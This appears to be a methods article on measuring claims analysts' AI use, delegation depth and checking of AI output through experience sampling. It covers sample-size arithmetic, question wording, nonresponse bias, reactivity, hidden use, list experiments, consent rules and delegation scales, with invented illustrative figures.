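Here *p* is the share of moments with AI in use, *n* is the total number of answers and *m* is the average number of answers per person. The within-person correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike two answers from the same person are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from two different people, and 1 if each person always gives the same answer. The factor in square brackets, which statisticians call the design effect, adjusts for repeated answers from the same person.

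Suppose analysts are using AI at 30% of moments and the within-person correlation is 0.2. Each analyst gives an average of 37.5 answers, so the design effect is 1 + 36.5 × 0.2 = 8.3, and the 5,625 answers give about as much precision as 680 answers from different people. The margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, compared with 1.2 points if all the answers were independent.

A substantially smaller margin of error would require more analysts, rather than more answers from each one. Doubling the study to 20 days would reduce the margin by less than a tenth of a point. Even an unlimited number of answers from the same 150 analysts would leave it at 3.3 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from which analysts are in the sample.

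| Invented design, 5 prompts a day | Answers | Answers per analyst | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 analysts, 10 days | 5,625 | 37.5 | 3.4 points |
| 200 analysts, 7 days | 5,250 | 26.25 | 3.0 points |
| 300 analysts, 5 days | 5,625 | 18.75 | 2.6 points |

The insurer employs only 200 analysts, so it would need to work with another company to reach 300. But surveying all 200 for seven days would give a smaller margin of error than surveying 150 for ten days, with fewer prompts in total. The risk of a one-week study is that the week may be unusual.

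These margins are calculated as if the analysts were a sample from a very large workforce, which is appropriate if the insurer wants to draw conclusions about claims analysts in general or about people it will hire next year. If it only wants to know about its current 200 analysts during those two weeks, a sample of 150 leaves out just 50, and the margin shrinks to about 2 points. The wider margin is safer for planning, because the formula doesn't account for anything that affects everyone at once, such as a storm that leads to many claims or a day when the assistant is down.

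The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the only direct evidence here suggests a higher value. In *The dark side of employee-generative AI collaboration in the workplace*, Hai, Long and colleagues (2025) asked 229 service workers to rate their use of AI each day. Day-to-day variation within people made up only 29.8% of the total, and differences between people made up the rest, which corresponds to a within-person correlation of about 0.7. At that value, the insurer's margin would be 6.2 points.

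The correlation between one person's momentary answers is probably much lower than 0.7. A rating that covers most of a day averages out the differences between tasks, such as drafting a letter at ten o'clock and talking on the phone at eleven. Some people also choose higher numbers than others on any scale, which raises the correlation between their ratings. If 30% of yes-or-no answers were yes and the correlation were 0.7, most analysts would have to be using AI almost constantly or almost never. A correlation of 0.2 implies a more believable spread, in which the analysts' individual shares of yes answers have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The insurer could estimate the correlation with a pilot of a few dozen analysts.

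Comparing groups takes more data than estimating a single average. If 75 of the 150 analysts are trainees and 75 are experienced, the margin on the difference between the two groups is about 7 points, twice the overall margin. For one analyst with an AI-in-use share of 30%, even if her answers are independent of one another, about 38 of them give a margin of roughly 15 points either way, which is too wide for an appraisal.

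Researchers often choose a sample size by rule of thumb instead of a formula. *Daily knowledge sharing at work*, a diary study, cites two minimums, 100 employees and 83 people, and its researchers recruited 120 to allow for dropouts. With 100 analysts, the insurer's ten-day design would have a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points. That may be enough to tell whether analysts use AI for a tenth of the working day or a third of it, but not to detect a rise from 30% to 33% the following year.

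### A prompt that takes under a minute

With 50 prompts per person, every additional question is expensive. The following draft has six, all of which people can answer with a single tap:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| 1. What were you doing when this prompt arrived? | A list of about a dozen tasks; something else; not working |
| 2. Was an AI tool in use for your work at that moment? | Yes; no; not sure |
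| 3. Were you engaged with it, or was it running in the background? | Engaged; background; both |
| 4. How much of the task have you handed over to it? | A small part; about half; most; all |
| 5. Have you checked what it produced? | Yes; not yet, but I plan to; no, and I don't plan to; nothing to check yet |
| 6. If a mistake in this work slipped through, how much harm would it do? | Hardly any; an hour or so to put right; serious cost to a customer or the company |

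If each answer takes seven seconds, all six answers take 42 seconds. Even at a full minute per prompt, 5,625 completed prompts would take just under 94 hours of the insurer's working time, spread over 150 people. A pilot should time real analysts answering the questions, since scrolling through a list of tasks may take longer than expected.

The first question excludes moments outside working time. The second and third together give the AI-in-use share with and without background use. If an analyst was writing to one assistant while another compared policies in the background, she should answer questions 4 and 5 about the one she was writing to, and the form has to include this instruction.

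Like the question in Epoch AI's poll, question 4 is only a crude measure of delegation depth. We need question 6 because skipping a check can be sensible when a mistake would hardly matter. Without it, the insurer couldn't distinguish an analyst who leaves internal notes unread from one who leaves letters refusing a claim unread.

Analysts who answer "no" to question 2 should still get questions of similar length, such as whether they have checked their own work. Otherwise they soon learn that answering "no" gets them back to work sooner. Their answers also provide a comparison, since an analyst who rereads neither her own letters nor the assistant's is treating both the same way.

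The prompt should show the time it arrived, as in "at 10:42". An analyst on the phone with a customer can't respond until the call ends, and by then she may have opened the assistant to write up her notes. If she describes what she is doing when she answers, the study will miss many phone calls and overstate AI use.

### "Right now" and "since the last prompt"

Asking what people are doing "right now" lets researchers estimate the share of time spent on an activity, but people are often mid-task when asked, so researchers learn little about how the task ended. Asking what they have done "since the last prompt" covers the whole interval, including short requests to the AI that "right now" questions would miss, but it relies on memory, though only of the last hour or two.

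The two wordings aren't interchangeable. If an analyst uses AI for five minutes in every 90-minute block and each prompt asks whether she has used AI since the last one, she will truthfully say "yes" every time. The insurer might then conclude that she uses AI 100% of the time, when her AI-in-use share is under 6%. The longer wording is better for counting, as in "How many AI outputs have you used since 10:42, and how many of those did you check first?" The answers can provide the numerator and denominator of an unchecked acceptance rate if the form also asks about outputs the analyst discarded.

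If a question asks about the time since the last survey, a missed prompt lengthens the period the next answer covers. Kuutila and colleagues emailed eight developers every working day for months, asking how often they had felt hurried, stressed or interrupted "since the last time you answered this survey". The response rate was 37.5%, so the average answer covered about 2.7 working days, and some must have covered far more. "Often" over one day doesn't mean quite the same as "often" over a fortnight. The insurer could avoid this problem by asking about a fixed period, such as the last 90 minutes.

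Neither wording works well when workers check the output after the prompt. Suppose an analyst receives a summary from the assistant at 10:00, starts checking it at 10:30 and puts it in the file at 10:40. She does the same with every summary. A prompt at a random moment in those 40 minutes has a three in four chance of arriving before she starts checking. A study that counted only checks already made would record 75% of such summaries as unchecked, even though she checks all of them.

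The option "not yet, but I plan to" reduces the error but relies on analysts to predict what they will do. Those who intend to check a summary may run out of time, and some will tick the option because it sounds responsible. It is better to ask about the same output again later. If an analyst says at 10:10 that she plans to check a summary, the next prompt can ask, "You had an unchecked summary at 10:10. What happened to it?" with the options that she checked it, used it without checking, discarded it or still has it. A summary still unchecked at the last prompt of the day needs a follow-up the next morning. Only outputs that the analyst has finished with should count towards the unchecked acceptance rate.

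### Studies that follow AI use at work day by day

Organisational psychologists have begun to track AI use over several days, mainly to learn how it affects workers. In one of the best-documented studies, Hai and colleagues recruited hotel and tourism staff in South China through personal and professional contacts and surveyed them twice a day for five consecutive workdays. Of the 246 people who agreed to take part, 229 completed both surveys on at least three days, which gave 1,050 matched daily observations.

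The method Hai and colleagues call experience sampling resembles a short daily diary. Participants answered questions about the day so far in two surveys, the first between 3 and 4 p.m. and the second between 5:30 and 6:30 p.m. The questions about AI were in the first survey, so the data exclude any AI use later in the afternoon.

Participants rated five statements from 1 ("never") to 7 ("all the time"), including "Today at work, GenAI participated in my decision-making process". The other four covered solving problems, recognising problems or risks, making predictions, and finding and evaluating information. Because the statements are about specific parts of thinking, they come closer to measuring delegation than a question about whether someone used AI. However, the average score of 3.51 can't be converted into minutes or a share of any task, and "participated" could mean that AI suggested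 one option or made the choice.

None of the questions is about whether people checked the AI's output. The closest is "Today, I cut corners to complete work assignments more quickly", which is about work in general. People felt more disconnected from their work on days when they reported more AI involvement, and they cut more corners and broke more rules on days when they felt disconnected. These results are weak evidence that AI makes people careless, because the indirect link was small, about 0.04 of a point on the seven-point scale for each extra point of AI use, and an unusually busy day could have raised all three ratings. Also, not everyone who sends out an AI draft unread would think of it as cutting corners.

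*How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* used a similar scale with design students. Over 14 days of teaching, it asked them how far they agreed with statements such as "Today, I used generative AI to support my design learning tasks". It acknowledges this limitation, noting that the scale does not distinguish students who critically compared and revised the AI's output from those who didn't.

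Other diary studies focus on the consequences of heavier use. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work*, found that on days when employees used AI more often, they felt they had learned more, which was linked to better performance at the end of the day. They also felt more overloaded with information, which was linked to worse performance and poorer recovery from work. *Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* (2026) followed 173 people in the United States for ten days. When AI supported more of their work, they were more likely to see it as a challenge, which was linked to more reported innovation, but also as a hindrance, which was linked to anxiety about being replaced.

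Both studies measure how much workers think they use AI, and neither abstract mentions whether workers check its output. That is a serious gap when interpreting the overload results, since people who check everything may feel overloaded because they are careful.

Studies of software developers have used more concrete questions. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) ran a three-week randomised trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, at a large software company. Every day, engineers received a message asking them to rate their productivity and energy, report whether they had used AI coding tools, and describe their day. Those with Copilot also described how they had used it, and the control group described how they might have. The company's systems recorded their code changes and time spent programming.

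The final sample contained 106 engineers, but completing one diary was enough to qualify. The answer to a yes-or-no question about the day also doesn't show whether someone accepted one suggestion or worked with Copilot for eight hours. The engineers came to see the tools as more useful over the three weeks, but their trust in the code did not change. Free descriptions of how people used the tools might mention checking, but without a standard question, an engineer who didn't mention it may not have checked or may not have thought to write it down.

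In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) came closest to collecting the data needed to calculate an AI-in-use share. They asked 22 developers at the software company SAP to document three ordinary workdays, noting when each task started and ended, whether they used AI for it and how helpful the AI was. The developers also rated their mental effort and productivity on each task. They recorded 445 tasks, or about seven per person per day, excluding one developer who didn't follow the procedure.

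Adding up the minutes of tasks that involved AI would give only an upper limit on the AI-in-use share, since developers may have used AI for just part of a task. An earlier paper on the same study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), reports that developers felt more productive on tasks where they used AI but also felt a higher mental load. Checking could account for part of that load, and some developers had complained before the study about constantly having to verify AI output. However, the task record had no column for checking.

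## Threats to complete and honest answers, and how to test for them

Even with a sound schedule and clear questions, an experience sampling study can produce misleading results if workers ignore prompts, tap through them without reading, change how they work because someone is asking, or hide what they do. The insurer can check its own data for signs of each problem, and it can measure some of the effects by assigning questions at random.

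### Missed prompts

In *Ecological momentary assessment* (another name for experience sampling), Wrzus and Neubauer (2022) covered 477 articles and found that people answered 79% of prompts on average. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021) covered 488 studies and found lower response rates in those with more days and more prompts in total.

Response rates in individual studies can fall well below the average. Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, sent 626 European adults an average of 11.5 prompts a day and got answers to 63.4% of them. The insurer's assumed response rate of 75% is reasonable but not cautious for five short prompts a day.

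Published response rates also depend on which participants are excluded. Reinhardt, Mayen and Wilhelm (2024), in *Uncovering the Missing Pieces*, report that 347 Austrian adolescents answered 72.2% of prompts. That figure excludes 46 others who answered fewer than three of their nine prompts. Including them would have lowered the rate to between 64% and 66%.

A response rate doesn't show whether the missing answers matter. If an analyst misses prompts because her phone battery is flat, the study loses precision but her remaining answers are still representative. If she misses them because she is busy, they may not be, since a backlog could be exactly when she leans on AI most. Suppose that a quarter of working time at the invented insurer is busy:

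| Invented figures | Busy moments | Other moments | All moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working time | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| AI in use | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Prompts answered | 45% | 85% | 75% |

Busy moments make up 25% of working time but only 15% of the answers, so the study would report an AI-in-use share of 26% instead of 30%. In general,

bias = covariance(answering, using AI) ÷ response rate

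Here the covariance is −0.03 and the response rate is 0.75, so the bias is −4 percentage points. Recruiting more analysts would not reduce it. If busy analysts used AI less than others, the study would overstate AI use instead.

The evidence on whether people skip prompts when they are absorbed in something is mixed. Reinhardt and colleagues asked adolescents at each prompt how absorbed they had been, and their answers did not predict whether they missed the next one. But the next prompt came two and a half or three hours later, when they were probably doing something else. Adolescents with poorer grades missed more prompts, which matters in a study of media use and school performance. In *Never miss a beep*, Reiter and Schoedel (2023) could predict whether someone would answer a given prompt from more than 400 variables about 592 people, their behaviour and their surroundings, so missed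 prompts were not purely random.

When people explain why they missed a prompt, they mostly cite practical obstacles. In an experiment reported in *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues asked students about missed prompts the next time they answered one. The students explained only 273 of the 2,366 misses. They attributed 70% of those 273 to being unable to respond and 7% to being too stressed. However, they had only 90 seconds to react to each prompt. The insurer should allow at least 15 minutes, since an analyst may be on the phone to a customer.

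An independent record of what people were doing when they missed survey prompts is the best way to look for bias. In *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*, Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021) got this record from audio recorders worn by 228 students. The insurer could use less intrusive methods. For example, it could compare response rates between quiet and busy hours in its claims queue, or compare logged AI use at answered and missed prompts.

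If busy hours are the problem, the insurer can give answers from those hours more weight, so that they again make up 25% of the total. In the example, this restores the correct 30%. It works only if the busy analysts who answer use AI as much as the busy analysts who don't. To test that, the insurer could pick a random tenth of the 1,875 missed prompts and ask about them later the same day. In the example, these follow-ups would show AI in use at about 42% of missed moments, compared with 26% of answered ones. Without such information, the insurer can be certain only that the true share for the sampled moments lies between 19.5% (if nobody was using AI at a missed prompt) and 44.5% (if everybody was).

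### Burden and careless answers

Two sets of experiments tested how long questionnaires can be and how often people can be prompted to answer them, and the results partly disagree. Eisele and colleagues randomly assigned 163 students to answer a questionnaire of 30 or 60 items three, six or nine times a day for two weeks. Students given the longer questionnaire rated the burden 0.62 points higher on a seven-point scale and responded to fewer prompts. For a woman prompted three times a day, the estimated response rate was 89% with 30 items and 84% with 60. Prompting students more often had no clear effect on burden or response rate.

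Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, found nearly the reverse for burden. Students who got nine prompts a day felt more burdened than those who got three, but answered a similar share of them (68% and 71%). In a separate experiment, students with 82 items per prompt felt no more burdened than those with 33, and response rates were again similar.

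Differences in pay may explain part of the disagreement. Eisele and colleagues paid 40 euros for three prompts a day and 80 for nine, and the higher pay could have made up for the extra interruptions. Hasselhorn and colleagues offered both groups the same amount.

However, the long questionnaire in Hasselhorn and colleagues' experiment did affect the answers. Students' mood ratings varied less from one prompt to the next, and the link between feeling good and behaving sociably was more than a quarter weaker. The students may have stopped thinking about each answer. If workers at the insurer did the same, their answers could hide a real tendency to check high-stakes letters more often than trivial ones.

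The insurer asks only six questions, while even the short versions have about 30, so length is unlikely to be the main problem, but interruptions may be. The participants in these experiments were students, and analysts with a daily quota of claims may be less patient.

Careless respondents can give the same answer to every question or answer inconsistently and at random, according to *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*. Neither pattern proves carelessness. An analyst who writes letters with AI all week will truthfully repeat the same answers, and quick answers may only reflect practice. A more direct test is an occasional item that tells people which option to choose. Eisele and colleagues included one on four days, and students got it wrong in 19 of 528 cases (3.6%). Ten students made all the errors, and four of them failed more than once. At that rate, the insurer could repeat its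 analysis without the few people who fail and see whether the results change.

To shorten the prompts, the insurer can ask each analyst only some of the questions each time. *Planned missing data designs in experience sampling research* reports that such designs gave unbiased estimates in simulations, with slightly larger standard errors. The insurer might always ask about the task and whether AI was in use, then pick two of the three questions on delegation, checking and harm at random. If AI is in use at 30% of the 5,625 answered prompts, each of the three would get about 1,125 answers instead of 1,690. Each pair would be asked together only about 560 times, so more data would be lost for analyses that relate two answers, such as whether analysts check more when the stakes are high.

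### When asking about checking causes checking

A worker who is asked five times a day whether she checked the AI's output may start checking it more. Researchers call this reactivity, meaning a change in behaviour caused by being measured.

The general evidence is fairly reassuring. In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues looked for such changes in 151 students from the same experiment and interviewed about 50 of them. Changes in behaviour were rare in both the ratings and the interviews. Over the two weeks, however, students answered faster, their ratings varied less, and they reported slightly less positive feelings. In interviews they said they had become more aware of their emotions, although their ratings of emotional awareness fell.

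But those questions had no right answer, and they were about moods and thoughts, which are hard to change at will. The respectable answer to "Have you checked what it produced?" is obviously yes, and an analyst can make that answer true by opening a file, so the insurer should test for this effect.

It could randomly split its 150 participants in two. One half gets the checking question from the first day. The other half gets a neutral question of the same length in the first week, such as how far along the task is, and the checking question only in the second. The outcome has to come from something other than the answers, because half the analysts haven't been asked. One candidate is a software record of whether the analyst opened the claim file between receiving an AI draft and sending it. The results might look like this:

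| Claim file opened before sending (invented) | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about checking from week 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Asked about checking from week 2 | 50% | 60% |

The ten-point difference in week 1 estimates the effect of asking. The early group's steady rate in week 2 makes it unlikely that the late group's rise came from something else that week, such as a warning from head office. If the early group had dropped back towards 50%, the effect would be wearing off, and the insurer could discard the first few days. Bouchan and colleagues similarly excluded the first two days of their study from the analysis to let people get used to taking part.

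The insurer can also have the software choose at random which prompts include the checking question, then compare drafts handled in the hour after that question with drafts handled in the hour after a neutral one. This detects a short-lived reminder effect but misses lasting changes, because an analyst who starts checking more after Monday's question will do so after both kinds of prompt. The comparison between groups is therefore more important.

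With 75 analysts in each group, that comparison is rather imprecise. If individual rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, however many drafts each analyst handles. The test would have a little under an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point effect and would often miss a five-point effect. Records from the weeks before the study would help, because the insurer could then compare how much each analyst's rate changed.

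Both groups know they are taking part in a study of AI, and knowing this may make them more careful. To detect this, the insurer could choose the 150 participants at random and compare their file-opening rate with the combined rate of the other 50 analysts. The comparison is fair only if few of those chosen decline. Participants might also open files without reading them in order to look diligent, so a higher rate wouldn't prove that they were more careful.

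If asking workers whether they checked the AI's output makes them check more often, the insurer's prompts will understate how often they accept it unchecked in an ordinary working week. The insurer could ask the question less often, or only at the end of the study.

### Comparing momentary answers with digital traces

Experience sampling largely avoids the errors of weekly recall, but its answers can still be wrong. In *Effect of experience sampling schedules on response rate and recall accuracy*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019) asked 20 people about their phone use over three weeks and checked the answers against software records from their phones. People answered more often and more accurately when the questions appeared as they unlocked their phones than when they came at random or fixed times. Bouchan and colleagues got a better response to prompts that a fitness tracker triggered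 after a spell of sitting or walking than to random prompts.

These results support sending prompts at convenient moments. The insurer can't estimate the AI-in-use share from such prompts alone, because the moments when people pick up their phones are not typical of the working day. It could keep the random prompts and leave each one open until the analyst next unlocks her phone.

Accuracy can also decline during a study. Eisele and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Verbeij and colleagues in which reported social media use matched recorded use less and less closely over time, which may be a sign of fatigue. The insurer can look for the same pattern by taking the correlation between analysts' yes-or-no answers about AI and the log for the same minute, separately for each week. If some analysts start tapping at random, but say "yes" as often overall as before, then

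correlation later = correlation at the start × (1 − share of answers that have become random)

A fall from 0.80 to 0.64, for example, would be consistent with a fifth of the answers having become random, but it could also mean that analysts had moved to a chatbot the log doesn't cover. The direction of the mismatches helps distinguish these explanations. An analyst who answers "yes" when the log is empty may be using a private tool. One who repeatedly answers "no" while the official assistant is open is either answering carelessly or hiding her use of it.

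### Hidden AI use

In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

The 57% figure doesn't show how often people did this, and it combines keeping quiet about a tool with taking credit for its work. It also comes from people who were willing to admit it in a survey. Someone may hide AI use from a manager but be frank with an outside researcher, so the share who would mislead an employer's study could be higher or lower.

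Workers have some reason to be wary of admitting that they use AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would pay to punish AI users. One group counted small pictures in a grid for a £1 bonus, and some of them could look up an AI's answer. Then 491 people in the UK, each with 40 pence of their own, could spend it to destroy part or all of these workers' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of bonus, and the spender gained nothing.

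| What the punisher learned about the worker | Average share of bonus destroyed |
|---|---|
| Had no access to AI | 10% |
| Did not use AI, as recorded | 10% |
| Did not use AI, by the worker's own account | 12% |
| Used AI for all five tasks, by the worker's own account | 32% |
| Used AI for all five tasks, as recorded | 36% |

Punishment rose steadily with the number of tasks done with AI. People who said they hadn't used it were punished slightly more than people whose record showed they hadn't, presumably because some punishers didn't believe them. Counting pictures for a bonus is unlike handling claims, and office colleagues can seldom destroy each other's pay. But they can affect each other's reputations and promotions, and the experiment shows that some people disapprove of AI use strongly enough to give up their own money to punish it.

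If managers can see individual answers, analysts are likely to report what they think their managers want to hear. They have a reason to under-report AI use if the firm restricts it, and to exaggerate it if the firm sets adoption targets. In both cases they will want to say that they checked the output. If analysts leave 40% of outputs unchecked but report a quarter of those as checked, the measured unchecked acceptance rate will be 30%.

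The insurer can test whether analysts are holding back without exposing anyone. If it has promised them that an outside team will hold their answers and managers will never see them, the form could repeat that promise above the questions at a random half of prompts. If analysts report more AI use or fewer checks when they see the reminder, some had been holding back. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that they answer honestly, since people who don't trust the promise won't trust the reminder either.

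### Asking indirectly

A list experiment lets people admit to something without revealing which of them did it. The insurer randomly divides its 200 analysts into two groups of 100 and asks each analyst how many statements on a list were true of them last week, but not which ones. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked through a lunch break" and "I spoke to a customer who had already complained." The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, "I used an AI tool the company hasn't approved to work on a claim."

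share for whom the sensitive statement is true = average count with it − average count without it

If the averages are 2.5 and 2.1 (invented figures), the difference of 0.4 means that an estimated 40% of analysts used an unapproved tool, but nobody can tell which ones.

This protection costs a great deal of precision, because the harmless statements add noise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is

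1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.28

or 28 percentage points either way. The true share could be anywhere from 12% to 68%. A direct question to all 200 analysts would have a margin of about 7 points if they answered honestly, and a list experiment would need about 3,300 analysts to match that. Suppose that only 15% admit to it when asked directly. The 25-point gap looks like concealment, but it is smaller than the margin of error on the list estimate alone.

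Using two lists makes the estimate more precise. Each group sees the sensitive statement on one list and serves as the comparison group for the other, and the insurer averages the two estimates. If answers to the two lists are unrelated, the margin of error falls to about 20 points. That is still too wide for a single claims office, so the method is better suited to an industry survey or a very large employer.

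The method also depends on people counting honestly and on the extra statement not changing how they answer the others. An analyst for whom all five statements are true reveals that the extra one is true of her by answering "five", so the list should include at least one harmless statement that is rarely true. Because the method estimates only the share of a group for whom the extra statement is true, it can't correct an individual's other answers.

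### Consent and access to the answers

A workplace study could adapt the arrangements in *Imagining Future Digital Assistants at Work* (Khaokaew, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2022), which followed 40 Australian workers for four weeks using prompts about their tasks and sensor data from their phones. Participants received a plain-language account of what the study would collect, signed a consent form and could withdraw at any time. The phones recorded only from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays, because the researchers thought constant recording was too intrusive. The researchers also disguised locations and removed names from the data. Participants received 600 Australian dollars in four instalments, with the largest at the end.

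Those workers dealt with a university, but claims analysts would be dealing with the insurer that employs them, so they need more safeguards. An outside team should collect the answers, keep the list linking names to data separately, and delete that list on a date that analysts know in advance. Managers should see results only for groups of, say, at least ten people, and should not learn who declined or withdrew. The insurer should also promise in writing not to use the data for appraisal or discipline. Paying for each answer would probably raise the response rate but would also reward careless tapping, so a flat payment that requires a modest minimum number of answers is safer.

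The law may require more than a signed form. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is valid only if people give it freely, and the European Data Protection Board, made up of national regulators, considers that employees can seldom refuse an employer freely. An insurer in the EU would therefore usually need another legal basis for handling the data, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion, even if it also asks for consent on ethical grounds. Since May 2022, New York State has required private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to give new employees written notice and obtain an acknowledgement. That rule would matter if the insurer added software logs to its prompts, but employees who acknowledge monitoring have not thereby agreed to join a study.

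## Measuring how much of a task was handed over

Even analysts who answer every prompt honestly may disagree about what "about half" of a task means. An analyst who decides a claim and has the assistant write the letter may count the letter as half the task, while a colleague who used to spend most of his day writing would count it as nearly the whole task. Researchers have tried to measure delegation depth more exactly by describing levels for people to choose from, having software classify conversations with AI, and estimating how many steps AI saved. Agents that work unattended require some separate measures.

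### Scales that workers answer

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) introduces the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement:

- H1: AI handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: AI needs minimal human input.
- H3: The human and the AI are equal partners.
- H4: AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The researchers built the scale to audit tasks across the U.S. workforce, comparing what workers want from AI with what experts think it can do. They treat H1 and H2 as suited to automation, and H3 through H5 to augmentation, in which AI supports a person who stays involved.

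The scale therefore describes how much human involvement a task needs, which can differ from how much it gets. A letter refusing a claim might belong at H4, but an analyst can still have AI write it and send it unread. The insurer needs levels that describe what the analyst did, in words she can read on a phone. These four could replace the answers to the draft prompt's question about how much of the task she handed over:

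| Answer | Invented example |
|---|---|
| 1. AI helped with a detail | She writes the letter and asks for a politer closing sentence |
| 2. AI did one part | AI summarises the medical report; she decides the claim and writes the letter |
| 3. AI produced a full version of what I had decided | She decides to refuse the claim and gives her reasons; AI writes the letter |
| 4. AI also worked out what to do | She uploads the file; AI decides whether the policy covers the claim and writes the letter |

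The insurer should report the share of answers at each level, since an average of 2.5 could mean that everyone is near the middle or that half the answers are 1 and half are 4.

In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) used a similar four-level code, from no AI to substantial or near-final assistance. They interviewed 13 teachers in Pakistan and coded how much AI help each one accepted on twelve tasks. Nine accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson planning, but none accepted AI-drafted learning objectives, a difference that a single rating for "lesson planning" would have hidden. One researcher assigned the codes from what teachers said they did or would do, so the study is more useful as an example of how to divide up a job than as evidence of how teachers behave.

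A short scale is also hard to apply to an analyst who asks AI whether to refuse a claim and then writes the letter herself, because she has handed over the decision but not the writing. A diary has room for three questions about each episode: who decided how to do the task, who did it, and who checked it. The answers would be "me", "both" and "AI", with "nobody" as a fourth option for checking, because skipping a check is different from asking AI to do it. The insurer should keep the three answers separate. If it scored "AI" as 1 and "me" as 0 and took the average, this analyst would get the same score as a colleague who made the decision herself and had AI write the letter.

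The questions should be about a task the worker has just done, because general attitudes are a poor guide to behavior. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to complete a data-science hiring assignment with an AI agent. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed during the task.

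Ma and colleagues asked participants to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. Without intervention, the AI agent tended to construct the missing record from the same variables it then used to make predictions, which produced high but meaningless accuracy. Eleven of the 20 submissions had this flaw. People who delegated more completed more of the assignment but were also more likely to submit invalid work. Because the study had so few participants, Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

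### Two ways of handing over the same task

Two analysts can tick the same level and still use AI differently. One adopts the assistant's summary as her own view of the case, while the other compares it with what she had already concluded. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the first dependent offloading, in which AI replaces a person's thinking, and the second autonomous offloading, in which AI supports it.

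They surveyed 589 people three times at two-week intervals. Participants rated four statements about dependent offloading, such as "I prefer to let AI generate the complete answer directly", and four about autonomous offloading, such as "I use AI suggestions as a starting point for my own thinking". The correlation between the two scores was only 0.08, so someone who scores high on one may score high or low on the other.

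That result doesn't show that people combine both approaches on a single task. Participants described their use of AI in general, so someone who reported both might accept complete answers for routine emails and argue with AI about reports. Some people also tend to agree with any statement, which pushes such correlations upwards and could hide a negative correlation.

Both types of offloading had the same correlation, 0.22, with feeling that AI made work faster and easier. But four weeks after the first survey, people who had scored higher on dependent offloading rated their independent judgement lower (a correlation of −0.30), while those who had scored higher on autonomous offloading rated theirs slightly higher (0.14). This is weak evidence that dependent offloading damages judgement. Zhu and colleagues did not test what participants could do without AI. They also did not measure judgement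 at the start, so people who already doubted theirs may have relied on AI more. Only 73 of the 589 participants were workers, and the rest were students.

The insurer could put these eight statements in a single questionnaire at the start of its study. The responses would help it interpret the momentary answers but can't replace them, because the responses describe habits and depend on how people see themselves.

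### Classifying conversations

Software can classify delegation from the text of conversations, which spares workers the questions. In its March usage report, Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations with Claude into five types and groups them into automation and augmentation. The examples below are invented:

| Type | Group | Example from a claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | "Translate this letter into Spanish" |
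| Feedback loop | Automation | "Write to the customer", then "make it shorter" |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The analyst and Claude work through several versions of a settlement offer |
| Validation | Augmentation | "Have I missed anything in this assessment?" |
| Learning | Augmentation | "How do flood exclusions usually work?" |

Anthropic (2026) reported in January that 52% of November 2025 conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, were augmentation and 45% were automation. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that augmentation reached 53% in February 2026. Anthropic notes that requests companies' own software sends to Claude are mostly automation, since often no person is present to reply.

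These categories describe the form of a conversation, which is only loosely related to delegation depth. If an analyst tells Claude to write up a refusal she has already decided on, the conversation counts as automation. If a colleague spends ten messages asking Claude whether to refuse and adopts its view, that probably counts as augmentation, though he has handed over more than she did.

In its June report, Anthropic (2026) also had software rate how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Apps, games and presentations received high ratings. Translations and calculations were among the lowest-rated outputs, because the source text or the numbers largely determine the answer. So a request to translate a document can be fully automated and still leave Claude very little to decide. Together, the two measures describe delegation better than the split between automation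 and augmentation alone.

The rating also varies with the product. For the same kinds of output, it was usually higher in Claude Code, where Claude works as an agent, than in chat or in Cowork, Claude's agent for office work. The average gap across all conversations was 0.37 points. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks, and the rest because they used Claude Code for different tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. If the insurer replaced its chat assistant with an agent, its automation share could jump even if the analysts' attitudes didn't change.

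Like other logs, conversations don't show what the analyst decided beforehand or did with the answer afterwards, and people's own accounts often differ from the classifications. Claude Code also splits a coding job into many small requests, and Anthropic's system labels each one as a separate task, so one large handover can appear as dozens of small ones.

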